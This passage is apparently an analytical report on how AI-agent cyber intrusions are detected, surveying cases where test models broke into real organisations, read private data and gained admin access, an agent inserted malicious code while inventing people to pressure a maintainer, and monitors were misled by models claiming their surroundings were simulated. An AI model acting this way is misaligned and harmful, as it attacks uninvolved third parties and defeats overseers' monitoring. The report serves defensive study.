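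Defenders played no part in ending the other two intrusions. In one, an internal research model lost contact with the target in its exercise, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's systems. It stopped when it eventually recognised that the company was real. In the other, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test prevented it. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model then got into a third party's system, gained administrator access with a password stored there, changed settings to make the system easier to reach and read one person's private information. It stopped when it ran out of computing budget.

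Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported for Fortune that two of the first three victims had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's statement gives no evidence that the third had. Anthropic first says that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not detected the activity, and that it was still trying to reach the third. Later in the statement, it says that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity", with no exception, and that it had since reached out to all three. The third may have replied by then, or Anthropic may have inferred its answer from never having heard from it. Anthropic says that it told the January victim, but not whether that victim had already noticed.

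The earliest of the first three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, so the longest went undiscovered for 12 to 16 weeks. The January intrusion went undiscovered for six to eight months. These would be long dwell times even for spies, but the agents were not inside for most of that period. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, including the time the model spent on its intended target. Visits this short are likely to be missing from breach statistics.

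The victim's logs of the January intrusion may well have expired by the time Anthropic found it, so Anthropic's transcript may be the only detailed record.

The victims missed the agents even though, according to Anthropic, Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The victims may have had little monitoring. Anthropic does not describe their defences, but the database Opus 4.7 attacked listed only 433 users, and an application that small may well belong to a company with no SOC.

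Anthropic did not notice for months either, although it had a transcript of every run. It says that real-time monitoring of the tests or a more thorough review of the transcripts would have helped. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed the January incident because the search left out a batch of transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million, about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

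The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did much better in July, when agents it was testing attacked real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the tests within an hour of the alert. The agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier.

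In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused it. AISI's alert depended more on luck, because the agent triggered it by using Tor to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The same attack over an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alert.

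### Attacks that people launched

The best-known case of a model provider noticing an attack is the spying campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025, by a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, and learned only by investigating that it was espionage against about thirty targets. The Daily Perspective's *Machine patience defeats human defenders* (2026) describes the attackers as backed by the Chinese state and says that they got into several of the targets. There is no public information on how long the campaign had been running before Anthropic noticed it, or how many victims had already found the intruders.

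Sysdig, a company that sells security for cloud systems, has reported three cases. In the earliest, on 28 November 2025, an intruder found credentials that a company had left in public cloud storage. The intruder was running code in the company's account eight minutes later and had administrator rights in under ten minutes. Cardiet (2026), in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots*, interprets this as a person at a keyboard using AI models to work faster. Sysdig reported only "multiple indicators" that the attacker had used a language model. The intruder was probably not an autonomous agent, and it is unclear who noticed the intrusion first.

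The next case, on 29 May 2026, looks much more autonomous. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes a language model carrying out a fully automated attack on a server used for writing and running Python code. The model broke out of a container and reached the credentials for the system that manages containers. Sysdig's researchers found the attack, but it is unclear how long that took or whether the server belonged to a real company.

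Sysdig named the agent in the third case JADEPUFFER. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, calls the attack the first documented case of ransomware run from beginning to end by a language model. The agent entered through a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and used it to attack a live database server elsewhere. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the encrypted items even by paying.

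The Langflow server was probably a honeypot. Clark does not call it one, but he mentions a file saved "inside the jail" and text planted for an intruder to read. If so, Sysdig discovered an attack on a real company by watching commands pass through a decoy rather than from the victim's own alerts. Clark times the agent's moves to the second but does not say when his team first looked at them, whether the team warned the database's owner, or whether the owner noticed anything before reading the ransom note.

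Clark's evidence that a model ran the attack is strong. The agent sent more than 600 separate sets of commands, many with comments explaining its reasons, and once diagnosed and fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. What a person did beforehand is less clear. The agent already had an administrator's password for the database server, and Sysdig never found out where it came from. Sysdig also could not see the agent's instructions, so a person may have chosen the victim and supplied the password.

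Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion that took less than ten hours. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* says at the start that AI breached the network "autonomously", but a later caption specifies that a person set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while specialised agents did the work and shared their results. The agents used more than 50 of the attack techniques in MITRE's catalogue. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the victim's security and left it behind.

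Unit 42 does not disclose who noticed the intrusion, or how. The victim knew about it by the time the attacker negotiated with the responders, but the first sign could have been an alert, a demand or the audit. The attack lasted ten hours, but that doesn't show how long it took anyone to discover it. The attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the files that configure the victim's cloud systems, but rules protecting those files from unapproved changes stopped the attempt. Unit 42 does not say whether this set off an alert, which would have given someone a good reason to look for the rest of the attack.

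In early July 2026, an attack framework directed up to eight AI agents at a time against a government's web systems. This is probably the attack reported on a Taiwanese government network, but Dream, the security company that published the case in August, declined to name the target. According to Cardiet, Dream recovered the attackers' workspace, whose 1,395 files covered 12 waves of attack over about four days. Dream called the framework "near-autonomous", but a person was still involved.

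Dream seems to have learned of this attack from the attackers' own files, and it told the affected organisations before publishing. That puts its discovery within about six weeks of the attack, but it has not been disclosed whether the government had already noticed. It is also uncertain how far the attackers got. Their files recorded 85 cracked accounts, of which 84 gave access to an internal system. Dream checked that proportion itself, but its spokesperson said the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach. These claims are hard to reconcile, and an agent's report of its own success is weak evidence.

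In the last case, reported by eSecurity Planet in October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up, entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. Cathedral said that this took under 12 hours and that its agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

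The two companies agree that the agents got in, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff noticed them. A company can confirm an intrusion from its logs once told where to look, just as defenders who missed a red team can find the evidence in their SIEM afterwards.

The table includes Hugging Face for comparison.

| Case | How much the AI did | Who noticed first | By what sign | Time from entry to discovery |
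|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | 80–90% of the work | The model provider | Suspicious use of its model | Not disclosed |
| Sysdig, November 2025 | Helped a person | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude, January 2026 | Every step | Anthropic | Search of test transcripts | 6–8 months |
| Three Claude incidents, from April 2026 | Every step | Anthropic | Search of test transcripts | Up to 16 weeks |
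| Sysdig, May 2026 | Every step, by Sysdig's account | Apparently Sysdig | Unclear | Unclear |
| JADEPUFFER, published July 2026 | Every observed step | Apparently Sysdig | Commands on a probable honeypot | Not disclosed |
| Government network, July 2026 | Nearly every step | Apparently Dream | The attackers' files | Under six weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Every step | The victim | Combined alerts | Under three days |
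| Unit 42, published September 2026 | Most steps, with a person making the main decisions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Cathedral, October 2026 | Unclear how much people directed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that clearly found the intruder on its own. One in twelve is not a reliable estimate of how often victims notice agents, because the twelve intrusions are not a representative sample, and in several of the other cases the victim may have noticed first without anyone publishing it.

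### Why the known cases mislead

An agent intrusion becomes public only if somebody discovers it, realises that an AI was involved and tells other people. Each of these conditions distorts the list of known intrusions, and does so differently for criminals and for laboratories.

Suppose hostile agents break into 100 companies and 30 of the companies notice. Two of those 30 realise the intruder was an AI and publish an account. A security researcher happens to find and report one of the other 70 intrusions. The public then knows of three cases, and the victim noticed in two of them. The detection rate calculated from these cases would be 67%, when the true rate was 30%.

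Now suppose that a laboratory's agents break into 100 companies by accident, and again 30 notice. The laboratory searches its transcripts, then finds and reports all 100 intrusions. The detection rate among known cases would be the correct 30%. A laboratory can report the intrusions that victims missed, whereas a criminal has the same records but no reason to publish them. Accidental intrusions could therefore look much harder to notice than hostile ones, even if victims noticed both equally often.

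Anthropic's search is the closest thing in the table to such a count, because it would have found an intrusion whether or not the victim had. But it covers only three victims. Even if Anthropic is right that all three missed their intrusions, companies might still notice most intrusions like these. If they noticed 63%, three independent victims would all miss theirs about one time in twenty (0.37³). The count also omits companies that kept the agents out. Some owners of the 9,000 targets that the research model scanned may have seen the scan and blocked it, but they aren't counted as successful defenders.

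Other laboratories have been less forthcoming. Willison (2026), who keeps a list of accidental attacks by AI models, reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. Google knew by July but disclosed it only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. The company said its model had done no harm and had stopped each intrusion once it determined that the target was real. Meta confirmed a similar incident after The Information had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Both incidents might still be secret if those journalists had not heard about them.

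The testing company Irregular was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The long list of accidental attacks therefore partly reflects problems at one company, and the laboratories' cases are not independent evidence of how often tests go wrong. Laboratories that use other testers may have had fewer accidents, or may not have searched as hard for them.

People also tend to find agents after hearing reports of them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for OpenAI's agents after other websites reported them. According to Willison's account, the foundation found unauthorised edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. The edits seem to have begun on 12 May, and the foundation's findings came out in October. Most of this was not a break-in, but it shows how much activity can go unnoticed in an organisation's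 records until someone has a reason to search them.

The agent's owner can also tell the victim. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists an OpenAI agent that reportedly got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June, after access controls had repeatedly blocked it. OpenAI notified the government, but the entry does not record whether officials had already noticed the blocked attempts.

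Defenders who notice an attack may never learn that an AI was behind it. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* reports that in May, RubyGems, a public library of software packages, closed new registrations after an attack on its engineers that involved hundreds of malicious packages. In September, three outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May, but nobody has established that this was the same attack. If it was, the defenders reacted within days, but the public did not learn that the attacker was an AI until about four months later.

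An agent intrusion becomes known only if somebody recognises the AI, so the known cases favour agents that are easy to recognise. JADEPUFFER's code was full of explanatory comments, and the attacker in Unit 42's case told the responders about the AI models. If an agent wrote code without such comments and its operator kept quiet, Mandiant could count it as an ordinary intruder in its statistics. The known hostile cases also depend on where researchers look. Sysdig looks at cloud systems and Unit 42 at clients who call for help, so an agent inside a small company that neither firm examines is unlikely to be among them.

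### What a model provider can see

If a hostile agent attacks the freight company through a commercial AI service, the company's own records show a login to the database from the wrong laptop. The model's provider, however, receives the instruction to steal customer records, the agent's plan, the password it has found and each command the model proposes. If the provider's customer is also attacking 29 other companies, the provider can see that too, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002.

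A provider can also notice earlier. Anthropic ran the records of its first three incidents through the classifiers that check its public products for hacking. The classifiers would have triggered almost immediately in all three, because the instructions described the task as an offensive exercise. A real attacker might not be so open, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many before the model had reached the internet, when there was nothing yet for a victim to notice.

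Those classifiers were switched off during the tests because security testing constantly triggers them. This also makes the result less impressive, since a classifier that flags nearly all hacking will catch criminals but also interrupt the many security professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission. The provider can see the commands but may not be able to tell whether anyone authorised them. In the government case, the attackers got past the models' refusals by describing their work as an authorised security test.

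Showing a monitor the model's reasoning can even make detection worse. Anthropic has another language-model monitor that reads transcripts after the event and looks mainly for sabotage. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the PyPI incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor judged its actions as if that were true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

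Removing the reasoning doesn't always work, though. With the internal research model, the same monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the commands and results. It caught the incident only because the model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company. A provider probably needs to check the actions both with and without the model's reasoning, and treat a large difference between the two assessments as suspicious.

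Anthropic also tested its coding product's built-in check, which can block an agent's actions before they happen. The check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the record looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the check is instructed to allow. OpenAI's responders may have made a similar allowance in June, when they traced a port sweep to a hacking test and let the test continue.

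Attackers can use commercial models and still make their activity harder for a provider to see, either by splitting a job among several providers or by using somebody else's account. The attacker Unit 42 described used stolen keys to call AI models through the victim's own cloud services. To a provider, those requests would seem to come from a legitimate customer, and they would be mixed with that customer's normal traffic. The victim would at least receive the bill, and might have logs of the requests if it had kept them.

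When attackers download a model and run it themselves, its developer has no connection to their copy and can't see how they use it. The instructions, reasoning and commands stay on machines that the attacker controls, so no classifier checks them and there is no account to close. Nobody can compare the attacks on thirty companies unless the victims share their evidence. If the attacker rents the machines, the cloud company hosting them may see only a customer using a lot of computing power and sending traffic to other networks.

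Willison wrote in July that Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, showed that such models could "stand toe-to-toe" with the best closed ones. Even if he overstated their ability, an attacker who wanted to repeat the GTG-1002 campaign would need only a downloadable model as good as the one the group used in September 2025. The victims would then have to find the intruder in their own records or hear from an outsider who had found it elsewhere. In the JADEPUFFER case, the outsider was Sysdig, which was recording a machine that the agent entered. Clark does not identify the model behind the agent, and his team did not need to know it to detect the intrusion.

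## What gives an agent away?

Sysdig's researchers could tell that a language model was behind JADEPUFFER partly because the code was full of comments explaining its purpose, but they did not say which model it was. Agents in other intrusions repeated work or reacted to errors within seconds. Some of these habits draw attention to an intrusion, and some show that the intruder is an AI, but few do both. For example, a burst of failed logins attracts attention, but a simple password-guessing program produces one too.

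| Sign | Could an ordinary script produce it? | Could a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of failed attempts | Yes | Not by hand |
| Repeating an action that has already worked | Yes | Occasionally |
| Many lines of attack at once, day and night | Yes | Only a large team |
| A sensible new approach seconds after a failure | Only if its author foresaw the failure | Rarely so fast |
| Invented account numbers or file names | Only if its author put them there | Occasionally |
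| Comments explaining each command | Only if its author wrote them | Rarely, in code meant for one use |

### Failed attempts and repeated work

During the Hugging Face attack, the agents stored tools and stolen data in two public repositories on the company's own site. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, analyses 510 files from these repositories in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). The agents uploaded the files over about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July. Most of what the agents tried failed, and they wasted a lot of effort. They wrote code for the same login procedure at least three times. They guessed file names one by one when listing the folder would have shown them all, and they attacked six copies of one program within six minutes, with identical results. A human attacker avoids this because time is scarce. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused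 by OpenAI agents* gives the example of an agent trying five hundred ways in where a person might test five.

How an intruder responds to failure is better evidence of an agent than how often it fails, since automated scanners also fail constantly against public websites. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, follows the same instructions on every machine it infects, so one patch or signature can stop every copy. An agent can read the error message and try something different. Elastic, which sells SIEM and EDR software, says that when a filter on outside addresses blocked the agents' early attempts at Hugging Face, they switched to reading files on the machine itself. JADEPUFFER's agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds.

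A skilled person could have done either of these things, though probably not so quickly. The best evidence of an agent is therefore a series of failed attempts, each a sensible response to the last and made within seconds of it. A rule that only counts failures cannot detect this pattern, so a person or another language model has to read the attempts in order.

The repeated work probably came from running many agents at once. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports the Cloud Security Alliance's explanation that parallel copies lost track of what the others had done. OpenAI similarly reports that after one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files, agents in separate test runs reproduced it. HiddenLayer also considers other causes, such as limited memory and sandboxes that reset between runs, and cannot tell which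 was responsible.

Ordinary programs also repeat themselves, and a backup job that retries a failed copy can look much the same in a log. Hugging Face could not see some of the clearest repetition at the time. Anyone reading the agents' files would notice three versions of one login procedure, but the sensors on Hugging Face's network would have recorded only the logins.

### Speed and working hours

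According to noze's figures, the agents together averaged one action every 11 seconds on 11 July. No one person could keep that up for a whole day, but a defender would have to connect the actions of hundreds of agents to see that pace. A defender who sees each account or machine separately may see nothing fast.

The time of day is a weaker sign. The agents' first recorded action came at 02:28 UTC, which is early evening in San Francisco and mid-morning in Beijing. Scheduled programs also run all night, which is why the freight company's backup account's activity at ten past three attracted no suspicion. Activity that continues for several days without regular pauses is better evidence of software, but it doesn't distinguish an AI agent from other software.

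SANS Internet Storm Center suggests watching for accounts that belong to programs but behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". The freight company's backup account should do one job every night. If it starts opening shared folders, trying other machines and correcting its own mistakes faster than anyone could type, whatever is using it is probably neither an ordinary script nor a person working by hand.

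### Invented details and explanatory comments

Language models sometimes invent details, and an intruder that tries to use one leaves an odd error behind. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe the November 2025 intrusion in which a person probably used AI models to work faster. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the attacker's script tried to connect to cloud accounts that did not exist, including one numbered 123456789012. The script also referred to non-existent code repositories and had comments in Serbian. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Is Turning Cloud Break-Ins Into a Race Against the Clock* adds that the code handled errors in unusual detail and used session names like "claude-session".

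These clues vary in strength. Amazon's documentation uses 123456789012 as an example account number, so a person who copied a sample script and forgot to change the number would leave the same trace. Careful human programmers also write comments and handle errors. A session named after Claude is much harder to explain without an AI, but it shows only that a model probably wrote or ran some of the code, not who was making the decisions.

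Some of an agent's false claims never reach the victim. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. Claude made these claims to the attackers, so a victim could have noticed something only if Claude then tried one of the credentials, and would have seen an ordinary failed login.

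At Hugging Face, the invented material was a clue, but it also made recovery harder. iTnews reports that thousands of lines of incoherent text filled the activity logs. The agents had also scattered harmless code from hacking exercises around the network, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Whenever responders could not tell the difference, they rebuilt the system. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, which took longer than expected because of this confusion.

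The advice on handling hallucinated text seems contradictory. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommends using AI to filter out hallucinated artefacts before they reach an analyst. But iTnews reports that the alliance, in its post-mortem, advises defenders to dismiss malformed commands as routine noise and pay closer attention to hallucinated text. Both recommendations make sense if the filter counts what it removes, because a hundred invented file names are good evidence of a language model even though they don't show what the intruder took.

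The agents also revealed their goal, because their searches contained the names of the tests they were trying to pass. This helped convince Hugging Face's responders that they were dealing with an AI, but it would be no use against an agent that a criminal had sent to steal customer records.

The post-mortem probably overstates another sign, the use of Hugging Face's own infrastructure to pass commands to the intruding software. It says no human would have used such a clumsy method, but human intruders also send commands through popular public websites, where the traffic looks ordinary. noze points out that the public services the agents used have excellent reputations, so contacting them would not have set off reputation-based alarms.

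None of the victims in the known cases has reported discovering an intrusion because the intruder behaved like an AI. At Hugging Face, these signs helped staff work out what kind of intruder they had. Elastic likewise recommends using them as context for other alerts, not as rules for blocking activity.

### Do existing rules suffice?

If the signs of an AI are mainly useful after discovery, defenders have to find the agent with rules that work on any intruder. McKerchar, writing for Sophos in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, argues that existing rules already do this. In McKerchar's account, the Hugging Face attack was conspicuous, detections already in place caught it, and the same signals catch people and AI.

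Elastic makes the case in more detail by matching about 50 of its own rules to the Hugging Face attack. One looks for a web server that suddenly starts an unusual program, and another for a search through files for several kinds of password. Others look for an account that reads many stored secrets in quick succession. Elastic recommends concentrating on four outcomes:

- A program that serves a website or processes data opens a command line or downloads something.
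- Someone collects credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A new or AI-related program contacts an unusual destination.

An intruder has to do several of these things to get far, whether it is a person or an AI.

The mapping shows that the agents behaved in familiar ways and that people had thought to write rules for such behaviour. It also gives companies a useful list to check against their own systems. But Elastic chose the rules after Hugging Face had published what happened, and a large enough collection of rules will contain a match for almost any attack. Elastic worked from public reports, not from Hugging Face's telemetry, and it used mock data when it replayed the attack through its software. In its post, Elastic promises to map "each stage" of the attack, but its summary says that the rules cover "multiple stages", and it disclaims complete coverage.

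A matching rule can still fail. Many of the 50 need logs from cloud services or from the software that manages containers, which a company may not collect. If 13% of the 50 were broken, as in the average company CardinalOps studied, six or seven would never fire. If each of the others raised one false alarm a week, analysts would have about six more alerts to investigate every day.

Hugging Face's main problem was that its tools gave low priority to the alerts they already had, so more alerts would not have solved it. McKerchar is right that existing detections caught the attack, but probably only after the agents had taken most of their actions. Elastic seems to accept that rules alone are not enough. It says that a security team would have faced thousands of signals in an attack like this one, and it sells an AI tool for connecting them.

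The Claude intrusions are harder to reconcile with McKerchar's view, because at least two victims missed an intruder that used basic techniques and did not hide. But those victims may not have had rules like Elastic's, or anyone to read the alerts, so their experience doesn't show that the rules fail.

A better test would run a set of rules, exactly as it stood on 8 July, on Hugging Face's telemetry from the following five days, including the company's normal traffic. The testers would record which alerts appeared, when, and how many harmless ones an analyst would have had to read first. Running the same rules on an ordinary week would give the false-alarm rate. Hugging Face would have to provide much of the data, and it may have good reasons not to.

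### Decoys that attract agents

The freight company could leave a file called "old database passwords" on a shared drive, containing a login that works only on a honeypot. An experienced human intruder might distrust such a convenient find, but an agent that can try everything with little effort has less reason to be careful. HiddenLayer found that the agents at Hugging Face had gone through every stored secret in a cluster and had tools for listing everything in the company's cloud account. They would probably have picked up a planted password.

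A fake password raises an alarm only when the intruder tries it. If an agent tries every password it finds, one fake is enough. If it tries one in ten at random, five fakes give defenders about a 41% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9⁵), and thirty give them a 96% chance. The bait also has to match what the intruder is looking for. At Hugging Face, one of the agents' tools searched a whole cluster for names connected with the test, so a file that appeared to contain the answers might have attracted the agents more than a customer database.

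A decoy like this detects an intruder but doesn't show whether it is an AI. To find out, defenders can have the decoy server display a short question or instruction in plain English, worded differently each time. A script written in advance will ignore it or fail, but a language model may well respond, because models tend to act on text they come across. Palisade Research's LLM agent honeypot and *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a paper from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, are earlier attempts to use this tendency against AI intruders.

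A person can also answer a question, so the decoy should time the reply. A script can respond within milliseconds, a person needs time to read and type, and a fast language model falls somewhere in between. If a sensible answer arrives two seconds after a new question, a language model probably wrote it.

Both tests can misidentify an intruder. A person may paste the question into a chatbot, and a model that reasons at length may take several minutes to answer. A model trained to ignore instructions from strangers may not respond, so silence is weak evidence that the intruder is not an AI.

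False positives matter even more, because agents are probably a tiny share of the visitors to a public honeypot. Suppose ten of a million visitors are agents. A test that recognises nine of them but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other visitors will produce about 100 false positives. If the honeypot adds a second, independent test that is equally accurate, and flags only visitors that both tests identify as agents, it will catch about eight of the ten agents and almost certainly nobody else. In practice the tests won't be fully independent, since a person using a chatbot might fool both.

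Mittelsteadt and colleagues want many more honeypots designed for agents. They argue mainly that hardly anyone knows how hostile agents behave in real conditions, and that policymakers have no good data on how common they are. They call on governments and philanthropists to fund research into decoys, and they want incentives for companies to develop commercial versions. They also ask organisations that already run honeypots to start recording agent activity. This last request looks the easiest to meet, because those honeypots are already receiving attacks.

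A network of this kind would make the list of known cases less dependent on where a few security companies look, but it would still provide only partial evidence. Public decoys mostly attract intruders who search the internet for any weak machine, and an agent sent to attack one particular company might never visit them. They also record attempts on decoys, which are weak evidence of how often agents get into real networks or how often the owners notice.

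### How long will the signs last?

Mittelsteadt and colleagues think that hallucination, the source of the invented details, is quickly becoming less of a problem. Their evidence comes from programmes that pay people for finding vulnerabilities. In 2025, AI-written reports of imaginary flaws flooded these programmes. By 2026, according to the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, AI-written reports were still common, but more reports described confirmed vulnerabilities than before AI. People may check such reports before sending them, so this is only indirect evidence about agents working alone. Models have also become much better at hacking. In 2023, they could barely complete the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level tasks, but by 2026 they completed nearly all of those and up to 73% of the expert-level ones.

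More skill could make an agent much quieter. An agent that succeeds at a step once in a hundred attempts will fail 99 times on average before it succeeds. At one in ten, it will fail nine times, and at one in two, once. But this assumes that the agent stops when it succeeds, and the agents at Hugging Face often didn't. HiddenLayer argues that effort no longer constrains attackers, since the agents wasted a lot of it and still got in. An operator who can make five hundred attempts has little reason to want a less wasteful agent unless the noise gets the agent caught.

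McKerchar expects stealth to be hard for models to learn because there is no public collection of stealthy techniques to train them on, and the training that makes them good at coding does not reward them for going unnoticed. However, McKerchar reports that Sophos found an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways around EDR software. Within days, the agents produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques. Such testing gives an attacker feedback on stealth that ordinary training lacks, although McKerchar does not say how many of the techniques worked.

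Agents may repeat less work as they learn to coordinate. OpenAI reports that the agents developed rules on their message board for sharing tools and resolving conflicts, but HiddenLayer's files still show plenty of duplicated work three days after the board appeared. A later version of the agents' tools encrypted routine messages that earlier versions had left readable, but HiddenLayer cannot tell whether this was a deliberate improvement.

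The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem acknowledges that its observations may not hold for better models or for agents directed by experienced people. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes one experienced group, apparently Russian state spies, that used AI to automate much of its work, from developing tools to phishing. Anthropic warns that fixed detection rules used to make attackers' work harder, but that attackers may now use AI to get round them quickly and easily. Rules that recognise a known tool, like those that missed CISA's red team at the federal agency, are especially vulnerable because an AI can write a new tool in minutes.

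Rules based on outcomes should last longer. An intruder who wants the freight company's customer database usually has to get a login and use it. A more careful agent may learn to distrust passwords found in convenient places, as experienced human intruders do, but it can be hard to tell a well-made fake from a real password without trying it.

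## What makes an agent hard to pick out?

An intruder who logs in with a real password leaves much the same record as the account's owner would. At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts could publish on the site, and shared the credentials with other agents. An upload from one of those accounts would have looked like a customer's. SANS Internet Storm Center concludes that once the agents could run commands inside the company, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials. Human intruders, including the BRICKSTORM spies and CISA's red team, also use real credentials to avoid notice.

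Ordinary administrative tools hide an intruder in a similar way, and human attackers have used them like this for years. Every large network has programs for running commands on other machines, copying files and managing cloud accounts. An intruder who uses them brings in few unfamiliar files for antivirus software to detect, so the defender has to judge whether a particular user had a reason to run a particular program that day.

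Traffic to reputable public services is also hard to identify as suspicious. Human intruders and the agents at Hugging Face have both used such services to control their software. A company can block an address that only criminals use, but blocking a popular website also cuts off its own staff.

The agents' work also came from what Hugging Face calls "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Many detection rules group activity by its source. Suppose the freight company has a rule that alerts when one machine has 20 failed logins in an hour. If sixty machines fail five times each, the rule raises no alert despite 300 failed logins. The company could fix this by also counting failures for each account and database. But an analyst trying to examine one of the sixty machines may find that it no longer exists.

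Criminals have long used networks of hijacked computers for the same purpose, but a person can't improvise on hundreds of machines at once the way the agents did. OpenAI gave each test run its own temporary environment, so the agents were probably spread out at least partly because of how the test worked, and an agent can be hard to pick out even when it isn't trying to hide.

### When the company runs agents of its own

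Until recently, a program that searched for passwords, ran unusual commands and tried another method when blocked was probably malicious. Many companies now run coding agents that do all of this as part of their work.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of telemetry from June 2026 on coding agents on customers' Windows machines. Of the cases in which a rule blocked an agent, 56% involved access to credentials, counted by the number of machines affected. In one case, an agent operating a web browser decrypted the browser's stored login data, as a password thief would. Sophos considers that case almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to block it.

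Another agent tried to install Python from its official website. Sophos's software blocked the Windows tool it used for the download. The agent tried several variations and, ten minutes after its first attempt, switched to a different tool, which the software also blocked. Sophos says that this kind of switching used to distinguish a human attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely. Trying a sensible new approach after each failure is therefore much weaker evidence of an intruder than it used to be, although it is one of the better signs that a known intruder is an AI.

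Sophos does not say how many machines it studied or what proportion of agents set off a rule, and it describes the change so far as "not large yet". *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives a better idea of the scale. Fishbein's employer, Intezer, sells automated alert triage and reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from its customers. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, were related to AI. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026.

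Intezer classified the AI-related alerts as follows:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app sets off a ransomware warning |
| Genuine risk | 5.8% | An agent that needs one password copies every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file |
| Real attack | 0.02% | A phishing email uses an AI company's name as bait |

The smallest category has only about 15 alerts. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. Severity ratings were little help in finding the attacks, because 55% of the alerts rated critical came from one rule at one customer, triggered by a developer's coding agent setting up its workspace.

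The growth figure may partly reflect Intezer's own growth, since it took on new customers during the period and Fishbein does not say whether the count adjusts for that. Intezer also benefits if companies worry about a flood of false alarms. The 0.02% is best read as a minimum. Reviewers would have classed a hostile agent as noise if they mistook it for a developer's agent, and the 73,000 alerts would not include an agent that nothing connected with AI.

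AI-related alerts are still a tiny part of the total, but they make investigation harder. Suppose the freight company's analyst sees password searches on the sales laptop and phones its owner, who says she has never opened a command line. A few years ago, her answer would have been strong evidence of an intruder. Now the analyst also has to find out whether she uses an AI assistant and, if so, whether it ran the searches.

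### Agents and their harmless twins

The analyst can't rule out an employee's assistant without knowing that it exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether software on a Windows laptop can find agents that staff use without permission. The test used 12 artificial agents, most of which contacted an AI service every few seconds and ran harmless commands in between. It also included nine harmless workloads. Three of these, called behavioural twins, ran the same program as one of the agents, with the same commands and timing, but contacted an ordinary service such as a software library. Most of the others were everyday developer tasks, such as installing a package. Three further programs used AI without being agents and were scored separately.

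The researchers compared two simple behavioural rules with their own tool, Agent Detector. The narrower rule flags a script or similar program that has an encrypted web connection open and has started a command line. The broader rule flags any program that does both. Agent Detector also checks whether the connection goes to a known AI service, and looks for AI tools in the laptop's settings and installed software. The researchers ran the whole set five times and counted the majority result.

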